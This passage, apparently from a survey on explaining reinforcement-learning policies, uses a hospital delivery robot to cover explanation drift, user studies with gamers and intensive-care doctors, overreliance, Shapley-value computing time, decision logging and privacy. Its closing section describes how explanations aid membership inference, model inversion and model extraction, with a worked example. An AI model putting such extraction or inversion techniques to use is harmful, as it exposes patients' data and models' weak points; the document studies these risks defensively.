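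In a maze test, the record held 250 runs from each of four experts, none of whom had made the whole journey. The method combined their routes, and the researchers could see whose runs it was relying on at each step. They could also change its behaviour without retraining, by editing the record. When they repeated one expert's runs four times over, 76 of 100 journeys used that expert's gate. When they kept only a quarter of that expert's runs, 17 of 100 did. At least 92 per cent of journeys reached the goal in nearly every setting they report.

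The medical test used records of more than 6,000 patients on general wards at a Californian hospital. A variant of the method predicted whether doctors would give a patient oxygen therapy about as accurately as an ordinary neural network did. For some unusual patients, the surrounding cases included both treated and untreated people, but the nearest neighbours could all have had the same treatment, so a doctor who saw only the neighbours would have had no warning. This variant imitates decisions without using outcomes, so it can show what doctors did for similar patients but not whether those decisions worked.

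The main weakness is that a user can inspect the cases the network treats as similar, but not why it treats them as similar. The explanation suits a doctor considering one recommendation, provided that privacy rules allow her to see other patients' records. An auditor would learn little from it about the whole policy.

### When an explanation goes out of date

Sun and colleagues also used the residual to detect a change in conditions. They let a simulated two-legged robot walk steadily, then disturbed its movements after 500 steps. The residual, which had been close to zero, rose sharply as the reward fell. But a change can also alter what happens next without altering how any situation looks. The robot would then find good matches among cases whose outcomes no longer apply, at least until its recent history began to look different.

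Such changes are common outside simulators. Dulac-Arnold and colleagues cite worn motors and pipes that slowly clog, which a controller often can't observe directly. Suppose the hospital widens its ward corridor, and each person's chance of having to step aside falls from three in ten to one in ten. With four people there, going through is now worth 20 − 8 − 2 = 10, but the network hasn't changed and still goes round. The explanation "With three people it would have gone through" is still true, but "It went round because going through would have been worse" is now false, even though the network still outputs 6 and 7.

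Fidelity can also change while the policy and its surrogate stay the same. If longer visiting hours raise the share of decisions in crowded wards from 5 to 20 per cent, the two-line rule's overall fidelity drops from 96 to 87 per cent.

Retraining, by contrast, changes the policy while the building stays the same. After retraining in the wider corridor, the robot should go through when there are four people and go round only when there are more than ten. Every stored statement about the number four is then wrong for the new version. Dulac-Arnold and colleagues describe retraining as routine, with each policy producing the data that trains the next. They also note that the more a new policy differs from the old one, the less reliably old logs predict its performance. The same applies to fidelity scores measured on those logs.

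| Explanation | What to recheck if the environment changes | What to recheck if someone retrains the policy |
|---|---|---|
| Interpretable policy | Whether the rule still performs well | The rule itself |
| Surrogate | Fidelity in the new mix of situations | Fidelity, after training a new surrogate |
| Feature attribution | The average or filler used for hidden inputs | All the scores |
| Counterfactual | Whether the change is still realistic | The result, by running it again |
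| Policy summary | Whether the chosen situations are still typical | What the policy does in them |
| Reward decomposition | Predicted rewards against actual ones | The predictions and their match to actual rewards |
| Similar cases | The residual, and whether old outcomes still hold | The choice of cases and their weights |

The drop in monitorability that came with GPT-6 Astra shows how quickly this can happen in deployed systems. A hospital that had approved an agent because staff could follow its reasoning would have had to repeat that check before switching models. It would also have had to keep the old version, because an investigator looking into an accident needs the policy that was running when it happened.

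## Do explanations help people do those jobs?

The message "Waiting because someone is about to leave; otherwise it would go round" can help the porter at the control desk in three ways. It may satisfy him, improve his understanding so that he predicts the robot's behaviour better, and help him do his job by taking over at better moments. A study that measures one of these effects gives little evidence about the other two. For example, a porter can find the messages reassuring and still mispredict the robot. He can also correctly predict that it will wait for three minutes but leave it there while a patient needs the medicine, because he assumes the robot has a good reason.

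Most research on explaining policies measures none of these outcomes, because it involves no users. Saulières counts user studies in 55 of 238 papers (23 per cent). An earlier survey by Milani and colleagues found them in 16 of 74 (22 per cent), according to *A Comparative User Evaluation of XRL Explanations using Goal Identification* (Towers, Du and colleagues, 2025).

### Three levels of evaluation

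Doshi-Velez and Kim (2017), in *Towards A Rigorous Science of Interpretable Machine Learning*, sort evaluations of explanations into three levels, from the most realistic to the most general:

| Level | People | Task | For the hospital robot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Application-grounded | Experts | The real one | Porters supervise the robot with and without messages, and the hospital counts mistaken takeovers |
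| Human-grounded | Usually lay people | A simplified one | Volunteers look at a junction on a screen and guess the route |
| Functionally grounded | None | A formal score | An engineer computes the fidelity of the two-line rule |

At the first level, the natural comparison is with the explanations people give each other. The hospital could ask an experienced porter to write the messages. If his messages don't improve his colleagues' decisions either, the task may not need explanations.

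*Explain To Decide* (2023), a review of explanations in AI-assisted decisions, lists three experiments for the second level. In forward simulation, people read an explanation and predict what the model will do. Many participants in xSRL's user study did this. In counterfactual simulation, people say what change would have made the model act differently. In a binary forced choice, they pick the better of two explanations, so the result measures preference and may reflect only how plausible the explanations seem.

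Deletion tests and fidelity scores belong to the third level. They are the simplest to run, and *Interpretability and Explainability* (2020) describes them as most appropriate for early feasibility studies. Using them assumes that a better score means a more useful explanation, which only a study with people can check. Doshi-Velez and Kim ask that the evaluation match the claim. Scores can therefore be enough for a paper that offers a faster way to compute attributions, but a claim that explanations help doctors prescribe better must be tested with doctors.

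### Describing an agent and predicting it

Anderson, Dodge and colleagues (2020), in *Mental Models of Mere Mortals with Explanations of Reinforcement Learning*, tested 124 people on a simple war game. At each of 14 decision points, an agent had to attack one of the four quarters of a map. It gained points for damage to enemies and lost points for damage to itself or its allies. According to an earlier paper on the same experiment, *Explaining Reinforcement Learning to Mere Mortals* (2019), the researchers recruited people at Oregon State University and excluded computer science majors and anyone who had taken an AI course. Of the participants, 78 per cent had played similar games for at least ten hours.

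All participants saw the map, the agent's action and the score. One group saw nothing else, a second also saw saliency maps, a third also saw a bar chart of the reward decomposition, and a fourth saw both kinds of explanation. Participants predicted each attack before they saw its explanation, so an explanation could help them predict only later attacks.

At the end, participants described how the agent made its decisions. The researchers marked these descriptions against four points, such as that the agent maximized its score and that it preferred large, healthy targets. The group that saw both explanations scored significantly higher than the group that saw none (p = 0.005), but the groups that saw only one did not. Across all groups, seeing the reward bars made a significant difference (p = 0.012), while seeing the saliency maps did not (p = 0.086).

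The marking scheme may have favoured people who saw the bars, because the bars display the agent's predicted score, and saying that the agent "maximizes its score" was worth a quarter of the marks. Of the 46 people who made that point, 36 had seen the bars.

A stronger result is that eight participants noticed a fault in the agent, and all eight had seen the reward bars. The agent's Q-values predicted heavy penalties for attacking allies, even though it never attacked them when it had another option. The Q-values still included penalties from training, when the agent had sometimes attacked allies at random. This supports reward decomposition for developers looking for errors in Q-values, although about 50 other people saw the same bars and didn't mention the fault.

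The explanations didn't reliably improve predictions. At three of the 14 decision points, the group with both explanations did worst and the group with none did best. At one of these, a participant without explanations correctly reasoned that the agent would attack the enemy with the least health. A participant with both explanations considered the agent's own health, then whether each target was a friend or an enemy, and chose the wrong target. At four other points, at least 75 per cent of the group without explanations predicted correctly, so explanations had little room to improve predictions. At two more, no group beat the 25 per cent expected from guessing.

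People who saw the reward bars also reported higher mental demand than those who saw only saliency maps, by about half a standard deviation. Anderson and colleagues suggest letting people ask for an explanation when they need one. That would suit the porter, who can already see why the robot has stopped when a bed is blocking the corridor.

### Which moments should a summary show?

In *Local and global explanations of agent behavior*, Huber, Weitz and colleagues (2021) tested policy summaries with and without saliency maps. They trained three agents to play Pacman, each with a different reward. One earned the normal score, one earned points only for the power pills that let Pacman eat ghosts, and one lost extra points when a ghost caught it. The 133 participants, recruited online, watched short clips of each agent. In one task, they described the agent's strategy and picked the objects that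 mattered most to it. In the other, they judged which of two agents performed better. The researchers blacked out the bottom half of the screen to hide the score.

Each summary contained five clips. Half the participants saw clips picked at random from recorded play, and the other half saw clips picked by HIGHLIGHTS-DIV, a method that favours important situations. Half of each group also saw saliency maps drawn over the clips.

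People who saw the important moments did better on both tasks and were more satisfied than people who saw random ones. Adding saliency maps made no significant difference in most cases, though the researchers found some evidence that the maps helped people see which information the agent relied on.

The measure of importance has to suit the task, however. Huber and colleagues first used the gap between the best and worst Q-values, but it worked poorly with Pacman's nine actions. Some of these were interchangeable, so an agent could ignore one and never learn an accurate value for it. They switched to the gap between the best and second-best actions. That measure would fail for the hospital robot, which can always wait half a second and then take the best route for 0.1 less reward. Its second-best action is therefore never more than 0.1 behind, and the crowded junction and the empty one get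 the same importance score.

### Could people tell what the agent was trained to do?

Predicting the next action is an incomplete test, because training maximizes the return over a whole run. Towers and colleagues tested whether people could work out an agent's goal. They trained four Pacman agents, each with a different goal: to eat dots, to eat power pills and ghosts, to survive, or to lose a life as quickly as possible. They then showed 100 people recruited online a moment from a game, with an explanation of one agent's decision, and asked which goal the agent had. Each person answered four questions for each of four kinds of explanation and rated their confidence in every answer. Random guessing would be right 25 per cent of the time.

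| Explanation | Correct | Correct when confident | Correct otherwise | Rated understanding (1–5) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Video of the agent in a similar moment | 53.0% | 57% | 46% | 3.56 |
| Rewards expected over the next 40 steps | 34.9% | 37% | 34% | 3.01 |
| Sentence about the next action | 28.7% | 28% | 30% | 3.50 |
| Saliency map (SARFA) | 22.5% | 24% | 22% | 3.23 |

People rated their confidence at one of the top two of five levels for over half of the 1,600 answers. Only 38 per cent of those answers were right, compared with 31 per cent of the rest. Confidence was some guide to accuracy for the video, but for the sentence about the next action, the answers people were most confident in were right only 21 per cent of the time.

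People's ratings of the explanations didn't match their accuracy either. They felt they understood the sentence almost as well as the video, but they were right only about half as often with the sentence as with the video. They gave the lowest rating to the forecast of rewards, which came second in accuracy. A team choosing by questionnaire would therefore have ranked the sentence above the forecast, even though people were more accurate with the forecast.

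With the forecast, people did well mainly on one goal, losing a life. They identified it correctly half the time, and could do so from a minus sign because only that agent had negative rewards. On the other three goals, their accuracy was close to chance. With the saliency maps, the most popular answer was wrong for all four goals. Towers and colleagues suggest that people judged the goal by the objects they thought would matter for it, and that the network relied on different ones.

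Towers had helped to develop the other three methods, though one of them, the sentence, did badly. The study also had no group that watched an ordinary clip of the agent playing. The most successful explanation was a video of behaviour from training, so a few seconds of normal play might have worked as well. The participants were members of the public, and a developer who knows what a reward function is might get more from the forecast.

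### Doctors who receive a recommended dose

Testing intensive-care doctors comes closer to the first level of evaluation, because prescribing is their job. In *Quantifying the impact of AI recommendations with explanations on prescription decision making*, Nagendran, Festor and colleagues (2023) tested 86 of them with the AI Clinician, a policy learned from the records of 17,083 patients with sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The policy recommends doses of fluid and of vasopressors, drugs that raise blood pressure.

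Each doctor read patient records on a computer and chose both doses for the next hour, for four practice patients and then for 12 that counted. Some records came with no advice. Others came with the doses that doctors had given to similar patients, with the AI's recommended doses, or with those doses and an explanation. Different doctors saw the same patient under different conditions, so the researchers could compare their doses:

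| Added to the patient's record | Average change in fluid (ml per hour) | Average change in vasopressor (micrograms per kg per minute) |
|---|---|---|
| Other doctors' doses | 70 | 0.04 |
| AI's doses | 90 | 0.05 |
| AI's doses and explanation | 85 | 0.05 |

The AI's advice changed the prescriptions significantly, and the explanation had no additional effect. Doctors rated the explanation poorly, about 2 out of 5 on average, and their ratings didn't predict how closely they followed the advice.

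These results measure influence rather than benefit. The table counts changes in either direction, and nobody knows the best dose for these patients, so a change of 90 ml could have been an improvement or a mistake. An explanation that made doctors follow the AI more closely would have helped only if the AI was right.

The explanation was also weak for this decision. The AI Clinician sorts patients into 750 groups and recommends doses for each group. The explanation listed the five measurements on which the patient was closest to the group's average. At best, this explains why the patient was in the group, but not why the group should get that dose. Some doctors said the listed measurements didn't seem physiologically plausible.

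### Overreliance

An explanation can also make decisions worse, by persuading people to accept bad advice. Overreliance means accepting advice that is wrong. To find out how much an explanation adds to it, researchers need advice they know to be wrong, shown to some people with the explanation and to others without it:

added overreliance = P(accept | wrong, explained) − P(accept | wrong, unexplained)

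Here P is the share of cases in which people accept the advice. Researchers should make the same comparison for correct advice, because an explanation that led people to reject all advice would also reduce overreliance.

Suppose the robot recommends 100 times that the porter leave it waiting, and it is right 80 times:

| | Without explanation | With explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Correct advice accepted, out of 80 | 60 | 76 |
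| Wrong advice accepted, out of 20 | 8 | 16 |
| Good decisions, out of 100 | 72 | 80 |

The explanation improved the porter's decisions overall, from 72 good ones to 80. It also raised his acceptance of wrong advice from 40 to 80 per cent, an added overreliance of 40 percentage points. If the robot's advice became wrong half the time and the porter kept the same habits, 67.5 per cent of his decisions would be good without the explanation and 57.5 per cent with it. A study that reported only overall accuracy or tested only a reliable system would miss this.

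Nagendran and colleagues review earlier results that fit this worry. In one experiment outside medicine, people moved further towards an AI's recommendation when it came with an explanation, and the quality of the explanation made no difference. In a study of a tool for choosing psychiatric drugs, explanations didn't protect clinicians from deliberately bad recommendations. Only 10 per cent of 50 general practitioners disagreed with wrong advice about a skin problem, though this figure doesn't by itself show whether explanations contributed to the others accepting it.

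In *Safety of human-AI cooperative decision-making within intensive care*, Festor, Nagendran and colleagues (2025) used deliberately unsafe advice in a much more realistic setting. They put 38 intensive-care doctors in a simulated ward with a patient mannequin, working monitors and a researcher playing the nurse. Each doctor examined six patients, choosing doses for each before and after seeing a recommendation on a screen. The researchers had made up the six recommendations, including two dangerous ones, such as a large increase in vasopressors for a patient whose blood pressure was already high.

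The doctors then said whether they would stop the recommended dose if it were about to be given automatically. They stopped 83 per cent of the unsafe recommendations, or 92 per cent counting requests for a second opinion. They also stopped 29 per cent of the safe ones. They let through about 13 of 76 unsafe recommendations and stopped about 44 of 152 safe ones, so stopping a safe dose was the more common error.

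Stopping a dose is only one measure of reliance. The researchers also calculated how far each doctor moved towards the advice:

influence = (final dose − first dose) / (recommended dose − first dose)

If a doctor plans to give 100 ml of fluid, sees a recommendation of 300 ml and settles on 150 ml, the advice has an influence of 0.25, because she moved a quarter of the way towards it. Safe and unsafe advice didn't differ significantly in influence. A doctor can refuse an unsafe dose and still end up closer to it than she would have been without the advice. On average, doctors changed their vasopressor dose by 0.08 after unsafe advice and by 0.01 after safe advice. Festor and colleagues attribute the difference to the unsafe doses being extreme. The doctors whom the unsafe advice influenced most also tended to ask for help.

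Neither intensive care study can measure how much explanations add to overreliance. The 2023 experiment compared advice with and without an explanation, but included no advice known to be wrong. The simulated ward study included wrong advice, but always showed an explanation with it.

Eye tracking gives indirect evidence. In *Eye tracking insights into physician behaviour*, Nagendran, Festor and colleagues (2024) recorded where 19 of the 38 doctors looked. The screen showed four explanations together: the difference in Q-value between the recommended dose and the alternatives, the predicted change in the risk of death, the most important measurements, and the three most influential examples from the training data. Doctors looked at the AI's screen more often when the advice was unsafe, averaging 962 fixations compared with 704 when it was safe. Nearly all of the additional fixations were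 on the recommendation itself. Each explanation got 94 fixations on average, up from 75, but with so few doctors this difference could be due to chance.

The doctors didn't look at the explanations more when the advice was wrong, which suggests that they weren't using them to work out what was wrong with it. They also didn't look back at the patient's chart or monitor more often. Perhaps they already knew that the dose was dangerous and so had nothing to investigate.

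The doctors' ratings of the four explanations didn't match how much they looked at each one. They rated the training examples lowest, at 1.4 on a scale from 0 to 4, but looked at them the most relative to their size on the screen. They may have found the examples interesting but useless, or struggled to make sense of them. Neither the ratings nor the eye tracking can show that an explanation improved a dose.

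### Are poor interfaces or artificial tasks to blame?

People who develop explanation methods can fairly object that these studies used clumsy interfaces and artificial tasks. The objection about interfaces has some support. Several participants in the goal study said the survey or the explanations confused them, and Towers and colleagues would rewrite the descriptions if they ran the study again. In the war game, people given both explanations had to work through bars and several rows of saliency maps for each decision. Huber and colleagues showed their saliency maps as raw heat maps and expect that better designs could help.

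A better screen can't supply missing information, though. People found the sentence about Pacman's next action easy to understand but learned little about the goal from it, because moving left is compatible with all four goals. Replacing one kind of explanation with another may not be enough either. After the disappointing results with saliency maps, Septon, Huber and colleagues combined summaries with reward decomposition instead, in *Integrating Policy Summaries with Reward Decomposition for Explaining Reinforcement Learning Agents* (2022). Towers and colleagues report that users in that study, too, performed poorly while feeling confident.

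The simulated ward is the best test of the complaint that the tasks are artificial. The doctors there caught most of the unsafe advice, a far better result than the general practitioners had with the skin problem. But the researchers acknowledge that their choice of extreme doses may have raised the share that doctors stopped, and they had told the doctors that nobody had yet tested the system on current patients. The realistic setting also didn't clearly lead doctors to pay more attention to the explanations when it mattered. And the complaint applies equally to the successes with reward bars and well-chosen clips, since that evidence comes from games.

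A more direct test would use the same ward and show half of the unsafe recommendations without explanations, but it would need many more doctors. Suppose that doctors let through 17 per cent of unsafe recommendations without an explanation, and that a good explanation would cut this to 7 per cent. Researchers would need about 160 unsafe recommendations in each half, or 320 in total, to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting that improvement at the usual level of significance. The 2025 study had less than a quarter as many.

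## How much time can an explanation take?

A computer may need minutes to produce an explanation, and a person may then need longer to read it and act than the situation allows. A porter who might have to take over from the robot needs the two together to fit a limit:

time to compute + time to notice, read and decide + time to take control ≤ time until the action can't be undone

An explanation must be ready before the robot enters the ward corridor, because the robot can't turn round inside. An investigator looking into last week's collision doesn't have this deadline.

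Dulac-Arnold and colleagues point out that a policy must choose actions at the pace of the system it controls. That pace ranges from milliseconds for a physical robot to minutes for a building's controls. If every action is to be explained, the explanations must keep the same pace. If each explanation takes a second and a robot makes a decision every half second, the explanations will be 30 seconds behind after a minute.

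### Why exact Shapley values take so long

Shapley values average over every order in which the inputs can be revealed, and 20 inputs have about 2.4 quintillion orders. However, the output depends only on which inputs are known, not on the order in which they arrived, so it is enough to evaluate each subset of inputs once. The score for input i is

φ_i = Σ_S [|S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n!] × [v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S)]

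Here n is the number of inputs, S runs over the subsets of inputs that leave out i, and v(S) is the output when only the inputs in S are known. The fraction is the share of orderings of the inputs in which exactly those in S come before i.

A set of n inputs has 2^n subsets, because each input is either in a subset or out of it. If the robot's network has 20 inputs, there are 1,048,576 subsets, and evaluating them at one millisecond each takes about 17.5 minutes. A half-second decision leaves time for 500 subsets, which is enough to calculate exact values for eight inputs (256 subsets) but not nine (512). With 30 inputs, the calculation would take more than 12 days.

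One evaluation per subset may also be too few. If the engineer fills in the hidden inputs from 100 recorded situations and averages the results, the computation takes 29 hours instead of 17.5 minutes.

Modern hardware helps by evaluating many subsets at once. In *Verified SHAP*, Boetius, Bassan and colleagues (2026) timed a program that goes through every subset, using prediction networks and a graphics processor. With up to 2^20 subsets, its median time was at most 9 seconds, even with 100 background cases. With more subsets, it ran out of memory. Nine seconds is much less than 29 hours, but the robot makes 18 decisions in that time.

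Their own method avoids visiting every subset by sorting the subsets into groups and calculating a guaranteed upper and lower limit on the network's output for each group. If the limits coincide, the group needs no more work. Otherwise, the method splits the group in two and repeats the calculation for each part. This gave exact values for a network with 25 inputs in 316 seconds. For one with 60 inputs, it took 13 seconds to calculate each value to within 10 per cent of the network's output, but it ran out of time or memory before reaching 1 per cent.

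The number of inputs poorly predicts how long this method takes. On one data set, it took 25 seconds for a network built from straight-line pieces and 670 seconds for one with smooth curves. It also failed to find tight limits on three data sets with fewer than 60 inputs.

### Estimating from a sample

Most software estimates Shapley values instead. The simplest way is to draw a few orders at random and average each input's contributions. Going through one order of 20 inputs takes 21 evaluations, from no inputs known to all of them, so the robot's 500 evaluations cover 23 orders. The typical error of the average is

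standard error = σ / √m

where σ is the spread of the contributions and m is the number of orders. If an input's contribution varies by about 3 points from one order to the next, the standard error is 3 / √23, or about 0.63. An input with a true score of 1 could then easily come out anywhere between −0.25 and 2.25, so the explanation might even get its direction wrong. Halving the error takes four times as many evaluations.

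Beechey and colleagues also describe the kernel method, which finds all the inputs' scores together by fitting a weighted sum to the sampled outputs. Boetius and colleagues object that a single run of such an estimator doesn't show how much its answer would vary. They repeated the kernel method 100 times on one data set to measure the spread, which took 346 seconds, while their exact method took 25. A hundred repeats is a demanding standard, though, and when the orders are drawn at random, the spread of the 23 contributions already gives a rough margin of error. A live display should show that margin or leave out scores whose sign is unclear.

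How long an estimate takes depends on more than the number of evaluations. *PolySHAP* (2026) reports that running time grew in proportion to the number of evaluations, and that running the model took up most of that time for a real image model. But in *GroupSegment-SHAP* (2026), three methods each made 50 calls to the same model for time-series data, and their times differed widely. The kernel method took 0.026 seconds per explanation, the paper's own method 0.47 and a third, TimeSHAP, 2.0. The slower methods spent most of their time on other work, such as preparing the altered inputs. A team therefore has to time the whole process on the machine that will run it.

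### Which models are hard to explain?

*Model Interpretability through the Lens of Computational Complexity* (Barceló, Monet and colleagues, 2020) proves how hard it is to answer several questions about a decision, for models that take yes-or-no inputs and give a yes-or-no answer.

| Question | Decision tree | Linear rule | Neural network |
|---|---|---|---|
| What is the smallest change that would reverse the decision? | Polynomial | Polynomial | NP-complete |
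| What is the smallest set of inputs that guarantees it? | NP-complete | Polynomial | Σ₂ᵖ-complete |
| Does a given set of inputs guarantee it? | Polynomial | Polynomial | coNP-complete |
| If some inputs are fixed, how many combinations of the others give "yes"? | Polynomial | #P-complete | #P-complete |

"Polynomial" means the time grows no faster than a fixed power of the size of the problem. For the other entries, every known method takes time that grows much faster than this in the worst case, and most computer scientists doubt that a better method exists. Neural networks are in this group for all four questions. For the last question, a linear rule has a fast approximation, but under standard assumptions a network doesn't.

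Finding the shortest possible reason for a decision can be slow for a large decision tree, as the second row shows, even though a tree seems to explain itself. The tests on the path to a decision guarantee that decision, but some may be unnecessary. Suppose a tree checks the robot's battery and then the head count, and sends the robot round a crowded ward whatever the battery reading. The path includes the battery test even though it made no difference, so the shortest reason would leave it out.

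These results describe the worst case, which Barceló and colleagues list as a limitation. Answering a restricted question can still be quick. If the robot's 20 inputs are all yes-or-no, checking every change to one or two of them takes 210 evaluations, which fits into half a second. Including changes to three inputs brings the total to 1,350, which is too many to finish in that time.

The difficulty of computing Shapley values also depends on how the method fills in hidden inputs. *On the Computational Tractability of the (Many) Shapley Values* (Marzouk, Bassan and colleagues, 2025) proves that decision trees allow polynomial-time answers when the filled-in values don't depend on the inputs that are still visible. If the values have to be realistic given those inputs, the problem can become NP-hard even for a tree. For neural networks, even the simplest version is hard. *SHAP Meets Tensor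 Networks* (2025) finds that for binarized networks, a simplified type, the calculation remains hard even at a constant depth, but becomes efficient if the network's width and sparsity are fixed.

An engineer can train a tree-based model to copy the policy and get fast attributions from it, as TabularSHAP does in XRL-Bench. But these attributions describe the copy, not the original policy, and the fast way of computing them may rely on situations that never occur.

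### A longer calculation can save reading time

Bassan, Amir and colleagues (2023) measured both the time to compute an explanation and its length in *Formally Explaining Neural Networks within Reactive Systems*. They explained whole runs of trained agents by finding inputs that, if fixed at particular steps, guarantee the same actions whatever the other inputs are. A program called a verifier proves this for each candidate explanation.

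In a small grid world with eight inputs per step, the runs were up to 14 steps long. Explaining each step separately took about one second per run and gave an average of 34 inputs to read. Accounting for how one step leads to the next also took about a second, but cut the list to 18 inputs, none of which could be dropped. Finding the smallest possible list took 39 seconds with the fastest method and gave an average of 7 inputs. Another method for finding the smallest list solved only 18 per cent of the cases within the limit of three hours per step, and its average time of 23 minutes covers only those cases.

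Suppose a porter needs half a second to read each input. The list of 34 inputs arrives after one second and takes 17 seconds to read, for a total of 18 seconds. The list of 7 arrives after 39 seconds and takes 3.5 seconds to read, for a total of 42.5 seconds. The long list is faster for the porter, but both are too slow for a robot at the corridor entrance. An investigator would rather wait for the short list, especially if she has to show it to a committee.

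### How long does the person need?

Takeover time is the time between a system's request for help and a person having proper control of it. A porter taking over a robot must know where it is and what is around it, as well as have hold of the joystick. A driver who has been watching the road needs less time to take over than one who has been reading.

Suppose the porter takes 2 seconds to notice a message, 3 to read its 12 words, 2 to decide and 3 to take control. The robot makes 20 decisions in those 10 seconds. It can stop outside the ward while he does this, which reduces its reward by only 2 points. A car at 100 kilometres an hour travels about 280 metres in the same time and can't safely stop just anywhere. A message that is quick enough for the robot could therefore be far too slow for the car.

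The porter can prevent a mistake only if the explanation arrives before the robot acts, which makes the explanation partly a forecast. If the robot has a 2 per cent chance of changing its plan at each decision, the chance that the plan stays the same for the 20 decisions made in 10 seconds is 0.98^20, or about 67 per cent, so about a third of messages sent 10 seconds ahead would be out of date by the time the porter had control. The display should therefore show "planning to go through" and update the message if the plan changes.

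A message that arrives during the action is more likely to be current, but reading it takes the operator's attention away from the corridor. People in the war game found reward bars more demanding than saliency maps, even though they had no robot to steer.

An explanation given afterwards can cover what happened, but can help the porter only with later decisions. Neither the war game nor the simulated ward varied the timing of its explanations, so they don't show which moment is best. A hospital could find out by giving porters the same message at different moments and comparing their mistaken takeovers.

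### Four ways to save time

Doing most of the computation in advance reduces the time an explanation takes during a live decision. In *Approximating Shapley Explanations in Reinforcement Learning*, Beechey and Şimşek train a network to produce Shapley values for any situation in a single pass. In a code-breaking game with 36 inputs, training took about 1.2 million updates for a model that predicts the policy's actions from partial information and 0.7 million for the network that produces the Shapley values. The totals were similar with 24 inputs. The researchers couldn't check these Shapley values against exact ones, which would have required too much computation.

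However, the explaining network can fall behind the policy. When the two learned together in a smaller game, errors in the explanations rose sharply as the policy improved. Giving the explaining networks 10 or 50 updates for each policy update kept the errors fairly low but required much more computing. A hospital that retrains its robot must also update the explaining network, or show no scores until it has.

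Another remedy is to show the porter one sentence and save the details for later. The sentence leaves out the margin of error and the less important causes, and the fuller analysis may contradict it. If the sentence gave the head count as the cause and the later calculation gives a faulty door sensor, the hospital needs to keep both explanations, because the porter acted on the first.

Explaining only unusual decisions saves computing and attention. The robot makes 172,800 decisions a day if it runs around the clock, and explaining one in a thousand would still produce about seven messages an hour. But filtering for unusual decisions hides routine faults. The hospital's language-model agent favours the ward at the top of its list every day, so the filter might never flag it. Staff may also take silence as a sign that all is well.

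An interpretable policy needs no separate calculation to explain an action, because the explanation follows from the policy, as Saulières notes. However, the hospital's policy may perform somewhat worse, and a person still has to read the explanation. A balanced tree with 769 nodes, the size of VIPER's tree for Pong, reaches a decision after about nine tests. A computer runs these almost instantly, but a porter might need half a minute to understand them.

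### What to log for a later explanation

An investigator can afford 17.5 minutes for exact Shapley values, but only if she can rebuild the decision. For each decision, the log should contain:

- the inputs exactly as the policy received them, and any memory of earlier inputs that it used;
- the version of the policy, its Q-values or action probabilities, and the action it chose;
- the times of the observation, the decision and the movement, since Dulac-Arnold and colleagues warn that most real systems have delays;
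- any command from a person or a safety system that replaced the policy's action;
- the message on the screen, when it appeared, and the version of the program that wrote it.

The hospital must also keep the recorded situations that it uses to fill in hidden inputs, because different situations would give different scores. For a language-model agent, the inputs include the full text it was given and everything its tools returned. Some records, such as the belief map of what an agent expects to happen, have to start during training.

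Storing twenty inputs, three Q-values, an action and a time takes about 100 bytes per decision, or 17 megabytes a day. If the robot also saves a 100-kilobyte camera image with each decision, the total rises to 17 gigabytes a day. The hospital could save space by keeping images only from the last few seconds before a collision or a takeover, but it has to choose that window carefully, because a 10-second recording would have missed the decision that led to the accident in the ward corridor.

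## What private or exploitable information can an explanation reveal?

The logs that let an investigator rebuild a decision also contain pictures of patients. An explanation made from the same data can tell its reader more than the hospital intended, and four things may need protection:

| What needs protection | How an explanation of the robot could expose it |
|---|---|
| People in the training records | A recorded run, shown as a similar case, includes a patient who stepped aside last March |
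| People present at the decision | "Ward 3 has the most urgent request" tells a visitor that someone in Ward 3 is very ill |
| The policy | Enough statements like "with three people it would have gone through" let a competitor rebuild it |
| Its weak points | "Waiting for the person by the door", when there is only a reflection, shows that a reflection can stop the robot |

The company that trained the robot may regard the policy as a trade secret, so copying it mainly harms the company, but someone who exploits a weak point in the policy can harm anyone the robot meets.

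### How explanations add to three risks

Membership inference means finding out whether a particular record was in the training data. If the robot learned partly from recordings made in an addiction clinic, anyone who can show that the training data included a recording of a certain man learns that he was there. Networks often behave differently on examples they trained on, such as by being more confident. Explanations provide further signs, such as how much the attribution scores vary or how large a change would reverse the decision. Explanations by similar cases may show the training records themselves, which makes inference unnecessary.

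Model inversion means reconstructing private inputs, in whole or in part. In an earlier example, going through the ward was worth 12 points with nobody in the corridor and 1.5 less for each person, and the average value was 9. Suppose the hospital deletes the head count from a report but leaves in its attribution score of −3. Anyone who knows how the value depends on the number of people, n, can solve

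12 − 1.5n − 9 = −3

and find that there were four. A head count is hardly sensitive, but the same calculation would work for an input that records whether a patient is infectious. This person's data need never have been in the training records.

Explanations can help someone extract a model, which means copying it exactly or approximately. Someone who sees only the robot's routes must watch it with three people in the corridor and again with four to find out when it changes route. A single counterfactual explanation reveals what it does in both cases. Gradients, which show how the output responds to a tiny change in each input, can reveal more. If a rule adds up 20 weighted inputs, a single gradient contains all 20 weights. Someone who has copied the model can then search the copy for weak points in private.

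In *Privacy Risks and Preservation Methods in Explainable Artificial Intelligence*, Allana, Kankanhalli and Dara (2025) reviewed 57 studies published between 2019 and 2024 and found attacks of all three kinds. They found no attacks that used explanations for property inference, which means learning a fact about the training data as a whole, such as the share of deliveries that went to a psychiatric ward.

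An explanation can also leak private information without an attacker. In one loan application example, an explanation that gives the length of someone's credit history also gives a clue to the person's age. A message about the robot might leave out the name of a medicine but mention the refrigerated drawer, which narrows down what the medicine could be.

### Five routes to an adversary

Oksuz, Halimi and Ayday (2026), in *SoK* (short for "systematization of knowledge"), compared 25 studies of attacks that use explanations. Thirteen concern extraction, nine membership inference and four inversion, with one study counted twice. They identify five ways in which an explanation reaches an adversary:

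- Target-released: the system explains its answer to the adversary's own query. A visitor might use a help screen on the robot.
- Attacker-derived: the adversary works out an explanation from the system's outputs. Switching off the help screen doesn't prevent this.
- Secondary disclosure: someone shares, leaks or steals an explanation made for another person, such as a porter's screenshot.
- Privileged access: a developer or contractor misuses information that is available only during training or debugging.
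- Released global artifact: the owner publishes a description of the whole model, such as the two-line rule, and can't take it back.

These routes matter because researchers often call an attack "black-box" whenever the model's weights are hidden, even though a system that hides every weight can still return gradients that make it easy to copy. Oksuz and colleagues also ask researchers to state who requested the explanation, whose data it concerns and who the adversary is. These can be three different people, as when a porter prints a report about a patient and a stranger finds it in the car park.

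### How much do explanations add?

An attack that succeeds with an explanation might have succeeded without one. Oksuz and colleagues therefore define the leakage due to the explanation as a difference:

added leakage = success with the explanation − success without it

Everything else has to stay the same, including what the attacker already knows and how many queries are allowed. Some studies come close to this comparison:

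| Risk | Model | Without explanations | With explanations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extraction | Classifier of handwritten digits | 95% accuracy after 1,000 queries | 95% accuracy after 10 queries |
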